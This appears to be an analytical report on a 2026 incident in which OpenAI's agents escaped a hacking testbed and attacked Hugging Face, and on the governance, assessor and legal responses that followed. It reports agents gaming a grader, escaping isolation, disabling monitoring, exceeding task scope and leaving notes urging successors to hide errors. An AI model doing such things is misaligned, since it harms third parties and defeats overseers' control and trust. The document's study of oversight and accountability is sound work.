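OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation. It traces the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given its models ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. It ran many agents at once and meant each to work alone, without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and shared what they found. From 11 July they spread through Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

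On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been trying to get solutions to the exercises. The August summary adds that most agents had already got an answer by cheating, but that many expected the automatic grader to reject it. These agents kept attacking for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models nobody can fully trust. METR likewise concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scoring. It found that about 700 of about 1,200 agents joined in. Some of the others refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Agents with similar abilities therefore behaved very differently in the same test, which thresholds based on ability can't capture.

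OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. The first unauthorised message between agents that it has identified was sent on 12 May, during training. A team at OpenAI saw such messages, and forbidden internet access, in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July didn't know that the agents were communicating. The security team fixed some weaknesses and the hacking tests resumed. Hugging Face then detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models four days later.

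Other AI executives soon demanded more information. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions at a press event because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, five weeks after it first admitted its part in the attack.

Other developers have had the same problem. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that Anthropic found its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Meta's model had internet access because an outside testing company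 had set up the test incorrectly. OpenAI's case is more worrying in one respect, because its test environment offered no direct internet access and the models found their own way out.

### What the framework required during the test

The 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking. The research model wasn't for release, so if it too was only High, the deployment rule never applied to it.

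The framework calls for strong security controls at the High level, and a test environment with a security flaw arguably fell short of them. OpenAI didn't admit to breaking its framework in either of its accounts. In July it said it would take the completed review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

If the research model was Critical, OpenAI should have had adequate safeguards in place while developing it, and it clearly didn't. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts read the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models were Critical. They have a decent case, since a model is Critical if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. The agents did something close to this without anyone giving them a target. But they worked in a large group with a great deal of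 computing power, and someone would have to judge whether Hugging Face's systems count as well defended. OpenAI did not rate the research model in its July or August account.

The framework's strictest requirements for development also start too late to cover the test in which a model is most dangerous. They apply to Critical models, but OpenAI normally has to test a model to learn whether it is Critical, and the framework tells testers to use a version that almost never refuses, so that they see its full ability. For a model that OpenAI hasn't yet rated, the framework leaves the safety of that test almost entirely to the judgement of the people who run it.

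These people relied on the test environment, which OpenAI called "highly isolated" in July and said in August that it had "tested and validated". OpenAI didn't identify who had done this or what standard the environment had to meet. The models got out by combining previously unknown flaws. It's hard to blame the testers for missing these, but they had good reason to expect that the models might find flaws in the environment, because ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit flaws in software.

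The table lists the protections that OpenAI uses elsewhere, and what it found when it examined them after the attack.

| Protection | During the July tests | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software | Not used | Can make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym |
| Automatic review of a model's actions | Not used | Would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
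| Monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works | Not running on these tests | The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off its filters, since a filter that blocks hacking would also hide how well a model can hack, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only alerts staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use of its best models, which it considered the riskiest work. Someone had therefore judged tests of hacking ability to be less risky, or at least less urgent to monitor.

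The claim about the extra day of warning is also weaker than it looks, because it describes OpenAI's current monitor. OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it had learned about the attack, so the monitor it had in July might have missed more.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. Agents could still keep running for an hour after the problem is spotted, but the burden of proof is on the people who want to continue.

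### Astra and the Critical threshold

While OpenAI was still investigating the attack, it had to judge another model, Astra, which had played no part in it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, after a few days of evaluations. The announcement included no scores and didn't name the experts whose assessments it cited, so outsiders could not check Astra against the published definition of Critical.

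OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. On 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure systems first.

Press reports differ from OpenAI's account on whether the company had to slow Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the framework required the slowdown. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but on the same day OpenAI wrote only that the model "may meet" the threshold. The framework's requirements for development apply only to a model that has reached the threshold,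 so the August measures are best understood as a precaution, like the one OpenAI took with ChatGPT agent.

After OpenAI determined on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it could continue development only if it had specified adequate safeguards. The company could argue that it had specified them in its August posts, which described isolated environments, restricted networks and constant monitoring. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, and it hadn't published an update by the time it had one. Outsiders therefore couldn't compare the August measures with a standard OpenAI had written beforehand.

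OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the determination. It said that the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests and that only a small group of testers can use the full abilities. This is a sensible way to release a dangerous tool, and outsiders can check part of it by trying to get past the refusals. But restrictions on customers wouldn't have prevented the July attack, which happened inside OpenAI with a model that no customer could use.

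### Pauses with and without a rule

OpenAI made several other decisions that summer and autumn that the framework explains only partly or not at all.

| Decision | Connection with the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| July: stop frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | None stated; an emergency response to the breach |
| 7 August: pause Astra work that lacks stricter security | Precaution, before any determination that the model was Critical |
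| Announced 18 August: two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run | Partly linked to Astra, but also covers other work |
| 1 September: determine that Astra is Critical | Direct use of a published threshold |
| September: stop training and evaluating the most capable models for 11 days | None stated; a response to another escape |
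| September: don't release GPT-6.1 Astra | No published threshold identified |
| 28 September: propose safety cases for training | An addition to the framework |

The August pause is the hardest to classify. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. But in its own post that day, OpenAI listed two developments that had made stronger safeguards urgent, the attack first and Astra second. The framework explains the pause to the extent that it was about Astra. If the pause was mostly about the attack, executives decided on it without a rule. It was probably about both, and OpenAI didn't separate the two.

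Fortune reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described a strong sense of urgency to improve safety practices across the industry and prepare for similar developments elsewhere. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack.

The stronger isolation soon failed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, citing an OpenAI post, reports that on 20 September a research model in training got around the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The failure came barely a month after the company had described its new controls, so outsiders had good reason to doubt its judgement about whether an environment was secure. In OpenAI's favour, it noticed the escape and stopped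 far more than the one training run.

A few days before that escape, OpenAI had disclosed six further safety incidents and announced a new process for reporting problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). The new process was useful because staff had seen warning signs in May that never reached the right people. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules matter about as much as thresholds do, because a threshold is little use if nobody on duty during an alert knows whether they may act on it.

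### The model that "didn't quite meet the bar"

OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It fell short because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, according to a summary in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It's easy to see why this worried OpenAI after July, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also gone far beyond their task.

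OpenAI hasn't publicly tied the decision to any threshold in its framework. The thresholds cover abilities, not a tendency to exceed instructions, so the framework has the same gap here as it had with the GPT-4o update.

The framework could support the decision only through its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If GPT-6.1 Astra is as good at hacking as its predecessor, OpenAI has to reduce the risk that the model misbehaves on its own, which is much harder if the model keeps leaving its assigned task. The framework doesn't define how often a model may exceed its instructions before it becomes unfit for release.

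The bar was therefore internal. OpenAI gave up a flagship product, so there's little reason to doubt that the decision was sincere. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the model missed the bar narrowly or by a lot, or whether OpenAI will apply the same bar to the next model. OpenAI didn't hold back the whole series, since it published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

### Safety cases

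A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators and companies use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be as rigorous as a safety case, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings problems that are hard to foresee.

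Safety cases would fill a large gap in the 2025 framework. Under its thresholds, OpenAI's strictest duties during development begin once it has found that a model is dangerous. With safety cases, staff would have to argue before each run that it was safe to continue, whatever level the model had reached. For the July test, they would have had to explain why the environment would contain the model and who would notice if it didn't. Doing so might not have revealed the unknown flaws, but it would have made the lack of a running monitor harder to overlook.

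OpenAI's first guidelines cover three subjects, according to Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

**Training.** Developers should remove exercises that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit weaknesses in a test. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of this awareness that would block further work. Automatic graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, because if they did, the model could learn to write harmless reasoning while doing something else.

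**Containment.** Developers should use their own partly trained models to attack the test environments and any service the models might reach, and then close the gaps they find.

A live monitoring system should alert a person on duty and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. Developers should keep records of what agents did that nobody can alter later.

Most of these measures respond to what went wrong in July. In the ExploitGym tests, for instance, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI is now training its models to report an exercise as impossible and stop, which would have given the agents less reason to look for help elsewhere.

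The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside the company or by customers. They also still depend on judgement, because someone has to decide whether an argument is convincing, and a company under pressure to continue can usually find an argument. In aviation, an outside regulator can reject the manufacturer's safety case. The value of a safety case at OpenAI will depend heavily on whether anyone with the power to reject it does so.

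### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, saying that upcoming models required an approach that "extends beyond" the current text. It had some reason to do so, because the framework's basic design dates from 2023, when the main worry was what customers might do with a released model. By 2026 OpenAI's most serious known incident involved a model it had never released.

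OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for its safety practices. The posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated Model Spec and several system cards, but no new Preparedness Framework.

The closest substitute is OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the company's safeguards stage by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. For outside customers, it adds protection against misuse. According to IT之家, the environments for training frontier models no longer have live internet access, and several layers of isolation separate them from the company's other systems.

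OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving a command, so deciding to stop a model now takes longer than stopping it. It works on the computers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a way to stop the model into each project.

Models in internal use are harder to contain because staff give them access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. Both failed or were missing in July, though OpenAI has since improved them.

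The November post describes current practice in more detail than the 2025 framework does, but it's a weaker basis for holding OpenAI to account because describing a practice doesn't commit the company to continuing it. Until the new version appears, OpenAI's published commitments are still those in the 2025 framework, and some of its most important practices are described only in blog posts that it could replace without revising any policy.

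In an essay from around ChatGPT's fourth anniversary on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose that all leading developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds (described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). They want to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

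Unlike tests that models soon saturate, perplexity changes gradually and doesn't require anyone to invent harder exercises. OpenAI has also promised to publish its own figures. But perplexity measures general ability, so it can't show whether a model knows how to make a weapon or will keep to its task. Companies could compare results only if they measured it on the same text and in the same way. OpenAI proposes to use it alongside other evaluations, which would bring back some of the problems with tests.

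In the essay, OpenAI also complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards, and says the September pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic used much the same argument when it dropped its commitment to pause, but OpenAI concludes that common thresholds should bind the whole industry. Until they do, every developer has a competitive reason to keep its own pauses short.

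### Outside investigators and the White House Accord

Soon after the July attack, OpenAI hired or consulted the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done in each network, and asked METR and Redwood to assess the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. The two reports aren't fully independent, since OpenAI had said the outside assessment would inform its own, but the public didn't have to rely on OpenAI alone.

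On 12 September Altman went further and pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar promise. On 29 September OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord, which is voluntary and not enforceable in court, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

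On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors, and said that this work supports its commitments under the accord. ITPro reads too much into that one sentence about an unenforceable accord when it takes it as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, though California did file a lawsuit over the July attack in the same week. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but regards them as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

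| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models | Six people spend four months examining whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI would notice | Covers only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, where METR had proposed a broad survey; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, isn't settled |
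| Transluce | Spends six weeks assessing OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of AI models | Helps to monitor and correct models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose all four. They are credible choices, but their relationships with OpenAI differ. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI, and mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. METR is freer to decide what to look for, and how, within its assigned run.

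Apollo's work comes closest to testing a safety case. OpenAI will let it examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting control, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The concern has some basis. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising later versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

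None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though thezvi considers such checking the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Transluce may come closest with a second assessment, which it and OpenAI plan to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. An assessor with that information could have told the public which standard GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet.

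### What the assessors may see and say

Apollo can study code, training data, records of training runs and unfinished versions of models. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide anything just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI decides when those reasons apply, and an assessor can't easily challenge a decision to withhold a document it hasn't seen.

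Access to people is more restricted. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's assessors, Apollo has to inform the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't report a problem through Apollo without management knowing.

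Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in the same article that only two of the four organisations really seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The July attack supports her point. One team knew about the May warning signs but the leaders who later needed that information did not, so an assessor who met only the leaders would have missed the signs too.

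If Apollo disagrees with OpenAI, it can publish its conclusions, along with its methods and the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. It can't publish anything based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

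Under these terms, Apollo could publish an unwelcome finding, such as that training had rewarded models for evading control, even if OpenAI objected. But readers might not see the data, and would then have to choose between Apollo's word and OpenAI's. METR's November review of Anthropic had the same weakness. The terms Apollo has described also give it no power to stop a training run or a release, so its influence depends on how much its report would embarrass OpenAI.

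OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments. In a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company said that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A pilot is a reasonable start when outsiders will handle some of the company's most sensitive secrets. But in September Altman promised employee-like access, not gradual progress towards it, and the four organisations have agreed to considerably less.

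According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the July attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. All three see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

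Thezvi doesn't claim to know whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, employees who are free to speak to an assessor may now be more careful about what they say.

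## California against OpenAI: what the law can enforce

OpenAI invited its embedded assessors in and negotiated what they may see, but California can act without the company's consent. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. It can also use older, more general laws, as it did when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face.

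### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

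| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Large developers | The public |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, no later than its release | All covered developers | The public |
| Add summaries of the model's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The public |
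| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All covered developers | The same office |
| Disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All covered developers | A suitable authority, such as the police |

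A framework has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use, but the developer only has to describe its approach to each. It could set its thresholds very high, or write that it rarely uses outside assessors, and still comply.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that harms many people one at a time, as the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege, falls outside this definition.

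The rules on release reports would have settled some earlier arguments about late and missing reports. A delay of weeks, like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law if the model met the computing power threshold. A developer also couldn't skip the report by declaring that its model isn't a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because the legal test is computing power. xAI's release of Grok 4.5 without a model card doesn't prove a violation, because developers can put the required information in any published document.

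Outsiders can't use California's public records law to obtain the incident reports or the summaries about internal use. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymised and combined information. Developers may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, which preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

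SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so if a developer runs a model for a month without a promised safeguard, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or many. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company has some of the duties but doesn't face these fines.

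### Protection for employees who report a danger

The attorney general can't enforce a framework without learning that the developer has broken it, and much of the evidence will be inside the company. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who report problems. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

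If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses.

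SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed agents sending each other forbidden messages might not qualify, though SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law available to other staff.

Protection also depends on whom an employee tells. This part of the law covers concerns taken to the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or outside assessors, so an OpenAI employee who took a concern to Apollo Research would get no clear protection from it, even though Apollo's role is to look for such problems.

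### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

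The clause concerns misalignment safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High hacking ability.

OpenAI reads the same clause as requiring them only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It gave this reading in the system card published with the model. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

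OpenAI reportedly argues that the safeguards weren't required, not that they were in place. If they were missing, the outcome depends on how the safeguard requirement is interpreted and on what the model could do.

| What is true of GPT-5.3-Codex | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| It has long-range autonomy | Breach | Breach |
| It lacks long-range autonomy | Breach | No breach |
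| Nobody can tell | Breach | Depends on how OpenAI must treat doubt |

The state would have nothing left to test under the Midas Project's reading, because OpenAI itself had classified the model as High. OpenAI's reading would also require the state to establish how autonomous the model was, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

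The Midas Project objects that OpenAI can't prove the model lacks autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model led international benchmarks for completing tasks without human help. That casts some doubt on OpenAI's finding but doesn't refute it, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fail to stay on task for more than a few hours.

When OpenAI was unsure about ChatGPT agent, it applied safeguards as a precaution. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it lacked a definitive test of autonomy but concluded that the safeguards weren't needed. The Preparedness Framework allows both approaches.

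Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the wording was ambiguous. But even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, as the Midas Project argues. A safety rule can hardly stop a release if the company is allowed to decide what the rule means in the document announcing that release.

A court would have to decide whether to read unclear wording in OpenAI's framework against the company. Judges often read an unclear contract clause against the party that wrote it, but they are more cautious about punishing someone for breaking an unclear rule, and SB 53 imposes penalties. The law has a good-faith exception for statements but none for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might therefore reduce the penalty without excusing a breach.

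The only official response Nolan reported was that the attorney general's office couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project couldn't sue OpenAI for the penalty because SB 53 lets only the attorney general do that, so if his office doesn't act, nobody will decide which reading is right.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted much more openly after the attack on Hugging Face in July. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced at the end of September that he had ordered the company to hand over information, and he sued it seven weeks later.

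International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that it created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* likewise cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. SB 53 isn't a separate claim, but it could still support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because California lawyers often use the word "unlawful" in that law to bring in violations of other laws.

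The state's main allegation is that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". For the tests, OpenAI had removed its usual protections, and in the weeks before the attack it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight, and that it broke its internal policies.

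The claim about oversight may be the easiest to support, since OpenAI has acknowledged that it wasn't monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. But the state will have to point to public statements that would have led people to expect such monitoring. OpenAI can also argue that it couldn't have foreseen what happened because the models used previously unknown flaws. But the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI could have predicted those particular flaws if OpenAI should have expected models with strong hacking skills to find some.

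Bonta also cites later disclosures. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also alleges that agents obtained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems and, in June, reached non-public data on Australian government websites.

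OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The others were not necessarily similar attacks, and some may have been trivial. International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks.

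The public can't tell how many incidents were serious because, according to the state, OpenAI has refused to provide the details. In the complaint, the attorney general's office says the company answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the office several times and hasn't found another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

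Bonta is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says these would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 per violation.

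That penalty applies to each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If a court found 80 violations, one for each reported incident, and held both entities responsible for all of them, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

OpenAI would hardly notice that amount. But the court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. A million violations would cost each entity $2.5 billion. The state hasn't published a total, so it's too early to tell whether the penalties would matter to OpenAI.

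The court-ordered changes probably matter more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also expects that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Unless the parties settle first, that account could answer questions OpenAI's reports and the outside investigators left open.

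OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem every major developer has found. He pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. OpenAI is right that it isn't the only company with this problem, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also committed break-ins. But other companies' incidents don't make OpenAI's testing lawful, and Bonta had a reason to start with the company behind the most serious known attack.

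The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

### Enforcing promises or judging conduct

SB 53 mostly requires a developer to follow what it has written. The lawsuit is about whether OpenAI behaved acceptably and told the truth, including on subjects that no framework covered.

| | SB 53 | The laws in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the state has to show | The developer broke its framework or a reporting duty, or misled people about catastrophic risk | Its business practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading, or it created a public nuisance |
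| Conduct that no framework covers | Largely out of reach | Within reach |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general; under the Unfair Competition Law, also private parties who have lost money or property |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation and defendant, plus any gains the court takes away |
| Court-ordered changes | None listed for breaking a framework | Possible |

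The Hugging Face attack shows why the state might prefer the broader laws. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so it didn't owe the public a release report. If it also broke none of the Preparedness Framework's few rules for internal tests, it faced no penalty under SB 53 for running the test badly.

Even the duty to report incidents may not have applied. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and a person is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a loss of control causes death or injury. Nobody has reported that the attack on Hugging Face hurt anyone.

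The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The state could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply because OpenAI designed the July test to provoke hacking, not deception. It would still have to show deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 losses of control might not meet those requirements, in which case OpenAI could have kept them to itself without breaking this rule. The agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI come closer to meeting the definition.

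One weakness of the general laws is that a company can't look up in advance what a judge will consider unfair, whereas it can read its own framework before a test to see what it has promised. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm to businesses and the public outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide how much risk a developer is allowed to impose on strangers to learn what its models can do. OpenAI made that decision informally before July. A judge would have to hear both sides and give public reasons, but would probably know less about AI than the people at OpenAI did.

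The broader law also lets private plaintiffs sue. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders, not damages. It lists incidents involving several developers' models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs such as these groups have to show that they lost money or property themselves.

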